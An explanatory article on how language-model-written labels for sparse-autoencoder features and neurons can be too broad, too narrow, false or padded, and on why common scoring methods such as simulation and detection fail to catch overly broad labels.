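# When richer explanations are worse: verbosity and overclaiming in machine-written interpretability labels

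## What are machine-written interpretability labels?

A machine-written interpretability label is a language model's short English description of what one small part of a neural network responds to or does. It may be a single word, such as "cities", or a sentence of thirty words. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained networks. The field depends on machine-written labels because the networks have far more parts than people could describe by hand.

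### Neurons and features

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called its activation. A neuron supplies one number in that list, and it fires when that number is above zero.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition: a network has more things worth representing than it has neurons, so it represents each one as a combination of many neurons. This causes some interference, which is tolerable because most of those things are absent from any given text.

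Bricken and colleagues also give a small calculation in which a neuron with two meanings produces a lower loss than a neuron with one, even without superposition. Suppose a network has a single on/off neuron and there are four equally likely situations, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the network can predict that token with certainty but must split its probability evenly among three tokens in the other situations, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two of the four, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

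A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the first one's activations to pull these mixtures apart. It rewrites each activation **x** as a sum:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **b** is a constant offset, each **d**ᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ(**x**), which is never negative, is how strongly feature i fires. Training penalises both the gap between **x** and its reconstruction and the total amount of firing. The second penalty pushes most of the fᵢ to zero on any one input. The features are the learned directions. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into between 512 and 131,072 features and studied one set of 4,096 closely.

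Features are easier to describe than neurons, but many are still hard to describe. *SAE-Audit* (2026) tested whether a concept name for a feature fits the passages where the feature fires weakly as well as those where it fires strongly. A quarter of sparse-autoencoder features passed, compared with 7% of neurons and 4% of random directions. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, compared hundreds of sparse autoencoders and found that the features with the largest share of the total activation are systematically less interpretable. Every label assumes that its feature has one describable subject, which is doubtful for many features.

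There are also too many features for people to label by hand. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, a set of sparse autoencoders for a fairly small open model, includes dictionaries of up to a million features each. Neuronpedia, the main public site for browsing features, lets users search 50 million features and similar vectors. A person who spent one minute on each, without sleeping, would need about 95 years.

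### From activations to a stored sentence

So researchers use a language model, called the explainer, to write the labels. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes a good example of such a pipeline, though its models and prices are somewhat dated.

The first step is to run the model under study over 10 million tokens of web text, in batches of 256 tokens, and record how strongly each feature fires at each token. This sample is too small to activate many features often. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for the model Gemma 2 9B, an average of 30% of the features in each layer fired no more than 200 times, and 15% never fired.

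For each feature, they then choose 40 excerpts in which it fires, each 32 tokens long, or about two lines of print. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, receives these excerpts with the activating tokens between markers and their strengths listed underneath. Its instructions are to describe the common pattern concisely and not to list possible interpretations, so it must give one reading even when the excerpts support several. Software stores the last line of the reply as the label. Usually another model, the scorer, later tests the label by using it to predict where the feature fires.

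Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labelling at $200 per million features. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, had estimated in July 2024 that earlier methods would cost about $200,000 for 1.5 million features. Other pipelines give the explainer different inputs. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* supplies 24 tokens around the point where the feature fires most strongly, and the ten output tokens that the feature most promotes.

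### One label, taken apart

Paulo and colleagues publish one label that begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and adds that these words often signal a return, a reversal, or a shift in position, state or context. In their illustration, the explainer receives five excerpts. Three contain the word "return" ("will return", "will contractively return" and "a return of responsibility"), and the other two contain "quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The feature does not fire on a fragment about frozen pizzas and snacks.

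The label is one sentence, but it contains at least four claims that a reader could check separately.

| Claim | How it fares on the published excerpts |
|---|---|
| The words are prepositions or verbs | "Retreat" and "circle back" fit. In "a return of responsibility" the word for the movement is a noun, and another excerpt in the illustration turns on the noun "regression". |
| They denote directional movement or change | All five excerpts fit, but all five concern going back, which is a narrower idea. |
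| They often signal a return, reversal or shift | Return and reversal fit. The word "often" protects the claim from almost any single counterexample. |
| The shift may be of position, state or context | A retreat changes position, and a return of responsibility arguably changes a state of affairs. None of the five clearly illustrates "context". |

The four-word label "words about going back" would cover all five excerpts. The illustration is abbreviated, though, and some of the 40 excerpts the real explainer works from may have justified the wider wording. The claim about grammar is the most exact part of the wider label and the part the excerpts most visibly contradict, unless the feature fires on the "of" in "a return of responsibility", which seems unlikely.

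### Who reads labels

Labels are meant to let researchers understand a feature quickly without reading the texts that activate it (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*). Lin, who founded Neuronpedia, also warns that automatic labelling often fails.

The feature browser Neuronpedia lets visitors search for features by the meaning of their labels, so a feature with a bad label is hard to find and easy to mistake for another. Its *Introduction* also lists 8.6 million individual neurons in 10 models, with explanations from community researchers.

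Labels matter more in attribution graphs, which Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes as partial records of the steps a model took toward an output. The nodes in these graphs are features, and hovering over one shows its label. So a reader's account of how the model reached its answer is largely a sequence of labels, and one wrong label can change that account.

Model audits also use these labels. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic used sparse-autoencoder features and attribution graphs, among other methods, to investigate the model's behaviour. Sometimes another model reads the labels. *AuditBench* (2026) gives an AI agent features and their written explanations to help it investigate models with hidden behaviours. Another model first removes the features marked as low-level or syntactic. A feature whose label opens with "prepositions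 and verbs" could be removed at this step, whether or not it has anything to do with grammar.

Activation explanations, a longer kind of text that became available to auditors in May 2026, describe in a paragraph or more what one activation encodes at one position in a text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces the method, uses it in the same Claude audit, and lists false details among the method's limitations.

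Some researchers expect much less from labels. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a paper on how AI agents use tools, treats them as "brief interpretability anchors" that help readers follow a table, not as definitive names.

### Four ways for a label to be bad

A label can be too broad, too narrow, false or padded. These faults need different and sometimes opposite fixes, so it is a mistake to group them under "inaccurate" or "too long", as people often do.

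EleutherAI illustrates overly broad and overly narrow labels with a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It predicts nearly all of the real firings (high recall), but also many that don't happen (low precision). The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. The firings it predicts do happen, but it misses every "won't stop".

Paulo and colleagues give an example of a label that is too broad. It describes tokens that come before or after prepositions, articles and words of possession or quantity, which covers a good part of English. Using this label, the scorer could tell activating from non-activating texts only 54% of the time, close to guessing. A more detailed label for the same feature, about food, leftovers and the pleasure of eating, reached 89%.

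Human experts write broad labels too. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features that experts had annotated by hand and found only 235 distinct labels. The experts had labeled 101 features "plural nouns", across two models and 18 layers. Even if that label is true of all 101, it doesn't distinguish between them.

Paulo and colleagues give an example of a label that was too narrow. It described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or shields one thing from another, but the feature also fires on "buff" and on "Buffy", the television character. A second label that included those words raised accuracy on the same test from 74% to 93%. Both labels are about thirty words long, so a reader could not have identified the worse one by its length.

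A false label names the wrong thing altogether. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labeled "third-person singular verbs" that did not activate on texts a model wrote to fit that label. The same paper describes a feature that responds to code in the programming language Dart, but whose label on Neuronpedia referred to web development instructions. Texts written from that label did not activate the feature either. This second label is too broad rather than false, and a model writing about web development may not include any Dart code. The test can therefore show that something is wrong with a label, but not which fault it has.

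Padding is the mildest of the four. Lin's example is "tokens related to the word 'story'", where "story" would do. In another case, an older method used 23 words to describe a feature that the newer one labels "sounds". Lin calls the extra detail unnecessary and "somewhat inaccurate", so the shorter label fixed two faults. As an extreme example, the Neuronpedia page for one feature contains thousands of characters of the explainer's unfinished reasoning. The explainer was trying to find a pattern in a set of unrelated excerpts, among them an antimicrobial peptide, a zip archive and a North Korean diplomat.

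### Saying too much, and sounding right

A label is verbose, or padded, when it contains words that add no checkable claim. Overclaiming is a more serious fault, in which a label asserts more than the available evidence supports. One form of overclaiming is unwarranted specificity, where a claim is narrower or more exact than the evidence warrants. The "directional movement" label is a little verbose because it strings together near-synonyms, and its claim about parts of speech may be an example of unwarranted specificity.

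A label overclaims when it goes beyond its evidence, so an overclaiming label can still be true. For example, Neuronpedia stores two labels for one feature. The short one is "Korean and Japanese". The long one restricts the feature to Korean grammatical particles that follow nouns, and names two of them. The page shows no activating texts, and the tokens that the feature promotes in the model's output include both Korean and Japanese words. The long label could be exactly right, since a feature can respond to one thing and promote another, but nothing on the page is a reason to believe it over the short one.

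Many readers would prefer the long label anyway, because it sounds like the work of someone who has looked closely. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reaches its decisions. An explanation can be one without being the other. They point out that training a system to generate explanations from examples of explanatory text favours plausibility but doesn't guarantee faithfulness. When people act on explanations, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. They give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning.

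Jacovi and Goldberg argue that usefulness doesn't prove faithfulness either. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though no highlight had anything to do with how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

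They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since every explanation simplifies and some input will always reveal the simplification. They would rather measure how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs. For labels, it makes sense to go further and assess each claim separately. The "directional movement" label may well be faithful about what the words mean but unfaithful about their grammar, and a single judgment of the whole label would hide that difference.

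## How do labels come to say more than their evidence supports?

A label that makes five claims has five chances to be wrong, however capable the explainer. The other causes lie in how researchers build labelling pipelines. Explainers work from small and often unrepresentative samples. Researchers prompt them to be specific and sometimes forbid them to express doubt. Most of the evidence shows which texts activate a feature, while readers usually want to know what the feature does.

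### More claims, more ways to be wrong

Two claims are never more likely to be true together than either is alone:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A) \le P(A)$$

The factor P(B | A) is the probability that B is true if A is, and it cannot exceed 1. So adding a claim lowers the probability that the whole label is true, or at best leaves it unchanged.

If a label makes five independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, the probability that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. About two in five such labels will therefore contain an error, even though each claim is likely to be true. With ten such claims per label, the share with an error rises to about two in three.

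Claims in a real label are rarely independent, because an explainer that misinterprets a feature will probably get several things wrong. Suppose a label makes five claims, each with a 90% chance of being true. All five would be true 90% of the time if they always failed together, but only 50% of the time if no two ever failed together. Labels would average 0.5 false claims however the failures overlap, so dependence changes how errors are distributed across labels but not their average number. These errors are hard for readers to notice because people often judge a detailed description more likely to be true than a bare one.

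Extra words don't always add to the risk of overclaiming, though. Paulo and colleagues publish the labels of several features that fire on one randomly chosen sentence. One label takes 29 words to cover proper and common nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts, which often denote organisations and sometimes indicate resources. Nearly all of this amounts to "nouns", and the words "or", "often" and "sometimes" leave hardly anything in it that could be false. But the label isn't much use, because a scorer given it could tell activating from non-activating texts only 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

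Detail that narrows a label, as in "'stop' after 'don't'", lowers recall but can raise precision. It becomes overclaiming when the explainer has no good evidence that the firings are limited to the narrower set of cases.

### What a clean sample can show

Suppose that every excerpt the explainer receives fits its label. The feature may still fire on other texts that don't. If a share p of its firings are exceptions, then n firings chosen at random will include no exception with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest exception rate that a clean sample leaves open at 95% confidence:

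$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Activating excerpts, all of which fit the label | Share of firings that could still be exceptions |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 300 | 1% |

Paulo and colleagues use 40 excerpts, while some pipelines from 2026 use only ten or five. Even if a label fits all 40 excerpts, one in every 14 firings could still be an exception.

The formula also assumes that the explainer wrote the label before reading the excerpts. In practice the explainer reads them first and writes a label to fit, so a good fit is to be expected. A handful of excerpts may share a formal tone or a topic by chance, and the explainer may include that coincidence in the label, so the label can only be tested on excerpts it hasn't read.

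Activating excerpts can't show which texts fit a label but don't make the feature fire. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature in the model Gemma 2 9B that fires on "station", "static" and "Stanford". An expert who compared it with a similar feature found that it seemed to cover every word beginning with "sta" except "state", which the other feature covers. An explainer could read thousands of the first feature's activating excerpts without finding this gap, because the feature doesn't fire on "state" in any of them. The natural label, "words beginning with 'sta'", would be wrong about "state", one of the most common such words.

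A sample also supports conclusions only about the population it came from, and many pipelines take their excerpts from a feature's strongest activations. Parkhamchuk and Payne, who audited labels for the small model Gemma 2 2B, report that the strongest activations often suggest one clean pattern, while the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of all firings, look different and much noisier. If 40 excerpts from the strongest 2% all fit the label, exceptions probably make up no more than 7% of that 2%, but the other 98% could in principle all be exceptions.

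A feature contributes to the sum that a sparse autoencoder computes in proportion to how strongly it fires, so a label that fits the strongest firings may fit the ones that affect the model most. This argument would justify a label that begins "when it fires strongly", but the labels quoted so far don't include that restriction.

The choice of corpus matters too, because a feature that looks rare or narrow in one corpus may look quite different in another. When Paulo and colleagues replaced their web text with the Pile, which is closer to the dictionary's training data, the share of features that never fired in their sample fell from 15% to 1%.

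Paulo and colleagues tested how much the choice of excerpts matters, using more than 500 features. For each feature, they gave the explainer excerpts from the strongest activations, excerpts chosen at random, or excerpts drawn evenly from each decile of activation strength. A scorer then tested each label on 100 activating texts, ten from each decile, and 100 non-activating texts.

Labels written from the strongest activations were more concise and specific, and better at ruling out non-activating texts. But they missed many of the weaker activations, and their average accuracy was lower. All the labels did worse on the weaker deciles, but those written from the strongest activations declined fastest. Paulo and colleagues point out that testing only on the strongest activations would have hidden the problem.

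Random and even sampling gave very similar results, and both could make labels too broad. The paired buffer and food labels come from this comparison. The narrow "buffer" label came from the strongest activations, and the explainer identified "buff" and "Buffy" only when it had excerpts from the whole range. For the food feature, the strongest activations led to the good label, while excerpts from the whole range apparently confused the explainer, which produced a label about prepositions and articles instead. So a wider sample protects against unjustifiably specific labels but doesn't guarantee useful ones.

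Texts on which the feature does not fire should help an explainer separate the pattern from its surroundings. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent, a language model that can make this kind of check by running its own experiments. For one feature, the agent wrote sentences about music videos to test whether the word "video" was enough to activate it. It concluded that the feature responds to recorded evidence, not to videos in general. The narrower label was supported because the agent had tested the broader one and found it wrong. However, such investigations cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, roughly 2,000 to 8,500 times what Paulo and colleagues paid for a label.

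### What the prompts ask for

Paulo and colleagues prompt the explainer for a short interpretation that thoroughly covers possible patterns, and tell it that it needn't mention uninformative examples. This keeps labels tidy, but an excerpt that doesn't fit the pattern can easily look uninformative. If the explainer ignores it, the label will omit the exception.

In one of the prompt's worked examples, three excerpts contain the idioms "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". "Common idioms" would have covered all three excerpts. By the formula above, three excerpts without an exception are consistent with an exception rate as high as 63%, so the words about sentiment have almost no support.

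In a variant of this prompt, the explainer reasons step by step. In the worked example, it checks for missed patterns and then finds the positive sentiment. Paulo and colleagues left the variant out of their main experiments because it was slower and scored no better. Still, an explainer that imitates the example will look for another pattern to add after it has found one that fits.

Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, study features in models that handle both images and text. They ask GPT-4o mini to complete the sentence "this neuron activates for ...". The prompt tells it to rely on consistent patterns and to "be specific; no hedging", but GPT-4o mini receives at most five samples, all from the strongest activations. With so little evidence, a hedge would give readers useful information about how uncertain the label is.

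The pipeline records some doubt about each label in a separate score. A second prompt has a model test the label on held-out samples and on random ones, and software stores the resulting F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. One published label reads "this neuron activates for facing direction relations" and has an F1 of 0.8. If its precision and recall are equal, one in five of the firings predicted from the label is false, and one in five of the real firings is missed. A reader who sees only the label can't tell how often it is wrong. Batra and colleagues treat the labels as a supplementary check and review them by hand, so little in their paper depends on them.

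Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, limit each label to 20 words. The labels help users understand why a detector classed a text as machine-written. The explainer receives ten documents that span every level of activation, including some on which the feature doesn't fire, so it has at least a little evidence about where the pattern ends. It also writes a three-sentence version that must cover the weaker activations, but the experiments use only the short label.

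The same prompt includes an instruction to make explanations "maximally specific", but not so specific that most or all of the examples no longer fit. Read literally, this instruction allows a label that doesn't fit a large minority of the examples.

A cap on length limits the number of claims in a label but not how strong they are. This pipeline labeled one feature "arxiv url path indicators", after arXiv, a website that hosts research papers. In the excerpts that Dugan and colleagues publish for this feature, it fires strongly on a slash in links to arXiv papers. The documents in which it fires most weakly, at less than a tenth of its maximum, contain links to the sites of two other publishers. The explainer had these documents but still wrote "arxiv". "Slashes in links to papers, mainly arXiv" is longer but fits the evidence better, so the four-word label is a mild case of unwarranted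 specificity.

Comparing the two pipelines gives only limited evidence about the effect of prompt wording, because their excerpts differ too. From the text of the prompt, it is reasonable to guess that a ban on hedging leads to overclaiming. A proper test would give both prompts the same excerpts.

### Inputs described, function assumed

An explainer that receives only the texts that activate a feature can describe only what activates it, but some features are easier to describe by their effects. Paulo and colleagues call a feature an output feature if it causes some property of the model's output that is easy to put into words. For example, one feature in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words related to reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple description, because their common trait is that a word about reputation is likely to come next. To describe them properly,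 an explainer would have to approximate the computation the model uses to make that prediction. A scorer given the ordinary label for this feature correctly judged whether texts activate it only 60% of the time.

An accurate description of a feature's inputs becomes an overclaim when somebody treats it as an account of what the feature does, for example by reading the labels in an attribution graph as the steps in a model's reasoning. Parkhamchuk and Payne describe a feature that anticipates a next token related to applications, according to a human researcher. Delphi, the labelling software that Paulo and colleagues released, described patterns in the input instead. A reader of that label would think the feature detects something the model has read, when it helps to determine what the model writes next. About 15% of the features that Parkhamchuk and Payne looked at were of this kind, and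 they report that every automated method they tried explained these features wrongly.

Delphi doesn't look at the output tokens that a feature promotes. Neuronpedia's pipeline does, which gives its explainer at least some evidence of function. Stronger evidence requires an experiment. Paulo and colleagues alter a feature while the model is writing and then measure whether the resulting text makes the label easier to guess:

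$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]$$

Here z is the label, i is text that the model writes while the researchers alter the feature, and g is text that it writes normally. A scorer model reads the text and assigns probability p to the label, and the averages are taken over many prompts. A high S means that the label describes what changes when the feature changes. Paulo and colleagues compare only interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention forces the same output every time, which is trivial to describe.

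Sparse-autoencoder features scored higher than random ones on this test. The scores also had a slight negative correlation with the ordinary scores, so features that were hard to explain by their inputs tended to be a little easier to explain by their effects. This fits the idea that some labels fail because the explainer looked for a pattern in a feature's inputs when the pattern was in its effects.

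### How often labels fail

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked by hand 50 labels that Delphi produced with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the explainer. The labels were for the first 50 features in a dictionary of about 16,000, from one layer of Gemma 2 2B. To pass, a label had to account for most of the feature's activations, be no longer than two brief sentences, allow for edge cases and weaker activations, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the output. Nineteen of the 50 labels failed at least one of these criteria.

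Seven of the failed labels were too broad or too narrow, which Parkhamchuk and Payne class as problems of sensitivity. Seven more described a feature's inputs when its output would have explained it better. Two were false, and three were unclear or too wordy.

One false label described a feature as responding to the preposition "on", when it responds to nouns related to television. The explainer may have made this mistake because it had often seen the phrase "on television". The other described a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u" as a detector of "short substrings". That label seems too broad rather than false, which shows how much these categories depend on who applies them.

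The 38% failure rate is a rough figure. The 50 features were the first 50 in one dictionary, and even a random sample of that size would give a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 52%. The auditors also set their own demanding criteria, under which an entirely correct label could fail for being long or for not mentioning an effect on the output. The audit therefore doesn't provide a rate of overclaiming, which would require knowing how many of the seven sensitivity failures were too narrow. It does suggest that wordiness is a fairly small part of the problem.

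The wordiest label in the audit illustrates the difference between verbosity and overclaiming. It used 89 words to list particular markers for days of the week and tokens from time ranges, leaving the reader to work out the pattern. Parkhamchuk and Payne replaced it with 14 words, whose core is "temporal information in formal event announcements". They considered the long label technically correct but impractical. If each listed token had activated the feature in the explainer's examples, then each item was close to certain, and under the conjunction rule, combining them would only slightly lower the probability that the whole label was correct.

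The replacement cuts 75 words and is much easier to use, but it makes stronger claims. It implies that the feature responds to kinds of temporal information that weren't on the list, and that it doesn't respond to "see you Friday at six" in a message to a friend. Both may well be true, but the word "formal" needs evidence that a list of tokens did not.

A label can also overclaim by being too general. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, describe a feature in Gemma 3 27B that Neuronpedia labels "lasting, enduring, eternal states". The texts that activate the feature most strongly cover all sorts of contexts, but the token with the highest activation is consistently "forever". Meng and colleagues trained a model to name features directly from their directions, and it labeled this one "forever".

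The Neuronpedia label would lead a reader to expect the feature to fire on "eternal life", "an enduring friendship" and "a lasting peace", but the published evidence gives no reason to expect any of these. The label is also verbose, since its three adjectives are near-synonyms. Here the shorter label is also the more specific one, so a reviewer who simply penalized specific labels would choose the wrong one. Strong activations alone can't rule out that the feature also fires weakly on "eternal", and checking this would require looking at the weaker activations.

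In another example from Meng and colleagues, the most strongly activating token is always "lively", in texts about debates, music and places. Neuronpedia's label is "energetic social activities and atmospheres", and the trained model's is "lively atmosphere". The word "lively" would fit the evidence better than either label. Meng and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate how the two kinds of label differ, so the examples don't show how common the fault is.

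Their second set of results is more useful for that. They inspected by hand 200 features chosen at random from a dictionary of 262,000 for a different layer of the same model. For 155 of the features, the strongest activations had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, the Neuronpedia label was accurate for 23 (11.5% of the 200) and inaccurate for 22.

This is far worse than the 62% that passed in Parkhamchuk and Payne's audit, though the models, dictionaries and standards differ. Much of the gap may come from the features without a pattern, where any label that names one is an overclaim and the only accurate answer would be that the explainer found nothing. Among the 45 coherent features, 51% of the labels were accurate, which is closer to 62%.

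Kim and colleagues found much the same division. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours with DECODE, which shows excerpts that activate a feature, taken from four bands of activation strength, alongside labels from three explainers. They had to sort all 16,384 features in a dictionary for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. They counted a feature as well explained if its labels matched the pattern in all the excerpts and distinguished them from non-activating texts. If the labels failed, the researchers decided whether the explainers had missed a pattern or there was none to find. Each researcher reached a final verdict on 85 to 106 features by hand, and a classifier extended those verdicts to the rest.

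The three researchers found that 45% to 51% of features were well explained and another 43% to 46% had no coherent pattern. The explainers had missed a pattern in only 5% to 9% of features, either in the form of the words, such as a shared prefix, or in their context. One researcher said that patterns in form are easier to overlook than patterns in meaning, which may be why an explainer treated "forever" as a concept.

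These percentages depend heavily on the classifier, which was not very good. Kim and colleagues compared the verdicts with a reference set that one of them compiled with the help of Claude Opus 4.8. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the classifier scored between 0.23 and 0.29, and the three researchers' combined results scored 0.62. The main finding doesn't depend on the classifier, though. Among the features that the researchers themselves judged to be badly explained, between 69% and 81% had no coherent pattern. Some of these may be output features, since Kim and colleagues had no separate category for output features.

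The labels may also have influenced the people checking them. Before reading the excerpts, one researcher read the phrases that the explainers agreed on, and later changed three verdicts to "well explained". For one feature, the shared phrase was "missing". The researcher found few matches at first, but on a second look, texts such as "citation omitted" seemed to fit. Kim and colleagues treat this as anchoring, a bias toward whatever one reads first, although "omitted" is arguably a fair example of "missing".

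Paulo and colleagues expect that a feature with no simple explanation will get a low-scoring label, so the score serves as a warning. Kim and colleagues tested a similar idea by using fixed score cut-offs in place of researchers. The cut-offs identified only 10% of the features that had no coherent pattern and rated 58% of them well explained. Stricter cut-offs would pass fewer of these features but also reject more good labels.

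## What can simulation-based scoring detect, and what does it miss?

Whether a bad label gets a low score depends largely on which texts researchers use to test it. Most scoring methods derive from one that OpenAI published in 2023 and share its main weakness, which is that overly broad labels often score well. They also grade each label as a whole, so a false or empty clause may not lower the score.

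### Explain, simulate, compare

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. The course notes Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarise the method. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL over 50,000 texts and gave GPT-4 the 20 that activated a neuron most strongly. GPT-4 wrote a short label. Another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then read the label and predicted how strongly the neuron would fire at each token of a test text. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations:

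$$\rho = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(s_i - \bar{s})}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_s}$$

Here aᵢ is the real activation at token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, the bars mark averages, and the σs are standard deviations. A score of 1 means the real and simulated activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

Suppose a feature fires on "stop" in "please don't stop now" but not in "at the bus stop", and on no other word in either phrase. A simulator given the label "stop" predicts that it fires on both. If each word is a token, the correlation between predicted and actual activations is 0.65 over all eight words, but it would be 1 over the first phrase alone.

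Neurons fire rarely, so a random sample of text may contain hardly any firings to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also tested labels on a mixture of strongly activating and random texts, a method called top-and-random sampling. Most labels still scored poorly, with an average of 0.147 in one fairly early layer. But OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, and took this to mean that those labels account for most of a neuron's strongest behaviour.

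Simulation is expensive because the scorer must produce a number for every token. Two later methods, detection and fuzzing, are cheaper because the scorer gives only yes-or-no answers. In detection, the scorer reads a label and several excerpts and picks out those in which the feature fires. In fuzzing, some words in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer decides whether the right words are marked. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that scoring a million features with a small commercial model would cost $4,700 by simulation and $125 by detection or fuzzing.

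Paulo and colleagues argue that little is lost by not predicting activation strengths. A sparse-autoencoder feature is inactive on nearly all text, so its activation varies mostly in whether it fires, and much less in how strongly. EleutherAI found a correlation of 0.61 between simulation scores and the average of the two scores that need less compute. This agreement is moderate, and the methods will often rank individual labels differently.

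Detection is also more forgiving, because the scorer doesn't have to find the word that activates the feature. A label that names the right word but the wrong context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues suggest using both.

### How "stop" gets full marks

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". A label that covers every "stop" still gets a high simulation score. Bills and colleagues had already credited Gao with discovering this neuron and with first noticing that labels were too broad.

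To put numbers on EleutherAI's version of the example, with "don't" and "won't", suppose that a corpus contains a million excerpts and that "stop" occurs once in each of 1,000 excerpts. The feature fires equally strongly on 200 of these occurrences, 150 in "don't stop" and 50 in "won't stop". The label "stop" has a recall of 1, because it covers every firing, but a precision of only 0.2, because 800 of the 1,000 firings it predicts don't happen.

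If we test the label on the five strongest excerpts and five random ones, the simulator gets the strong excerpts right because all five contain "stop". The label loses marks only if one of the random excerpts contains a "stop" that doesn't activate the feature. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − 0.0008)⁵, or about 0.4%, so the label gets a perfect score in roughly 249 tests out of 250. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) make the same argument in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, using a neuron that fires only on "2000" and a label that adds "2001".

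Detection is hardly better. EleutherAI's version uses 50 activating excerpts and 20 random non-activating ones, and the chance that any of the 20 contains "stop" is 1.6%. With the 100 non-activating excerpts that Paulo and colleagues use, the chance is still only 7.7%, and if one did contain "stop", the label would usually cause only one wrong answer out of 200.

Fuzzing doesn't help in this case either. Misplaced markers surround random words, so a scorer with the label "stop" only needs to check whether "stop" is marked. EleutherAI also found that its scorer almost completely failed to recognise wrongly marked excerpts, and suspected that the task was too hard.

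Scoring the label on the whole corpus would expose the problem, but only with a suitable measure:

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correlation | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 99.96% |
| "'stop' after 'don't'" | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 87.5% |
| "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

Balanced accuracy, which EleutherAI uses for detection and fuzzing, averages the share of correct answers on activating excerpts and the share on non-activating ones. The corpus has 999,800 non-activating excerpts, so 800 mistakes on them lower the second share by only about 0.08 percentage points. The broad label therefore gets an almost perfect balanced accuracy, far above the narrow label's, while F1 and correlation rank the narrow label higher.

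In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures for this kind of bias. They took the correct concept for a neuron and made it too narrow by randomly deleting half of its positive cases, or too broad by adding as many false ones. A sound measure should give the damaged version a lower score. A measure passed if its score fell by at least a thousandth of its range for more than 90% of neurons.

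Only five measures clearly passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, and two others that also account for both precision and recall. When the concept was too broad, balanced accuracy fell for 54% of neurons, and recall fell for none. Precision had the opposite bias, falling for only 46% of neurons when the concept was too narrow.

Correlation passed both tests on a uniform sample of texts, where the correlation score fell for over 99% of neurons. With top-and-random sampling, the score fell for only 60% of neurons when the concept was too broad. The formula was the same in both cases, so the choice of texts caused the failure.

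Real labels don't become too broad by acquiring random extra cases, but Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results when they repeated the test with real broader categories. They also point out that the most common check, showing people the examples that activate a neuron most strongly and asking whether the label fits, measures only recall. If a neuron responds to pets, the label "animal" passes that check as easily as "pet".

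Uniform samples are impractical for rare features, though. In the "stop" corpus, a test with 50 firings would need about 250,000 excerpts. Zhang and Wang give the example of a feature that fires on Socrates and Los Angeles, about 0.01% of tokens. A uniform sample could easily contain neither, and then it wouldn't test the label.

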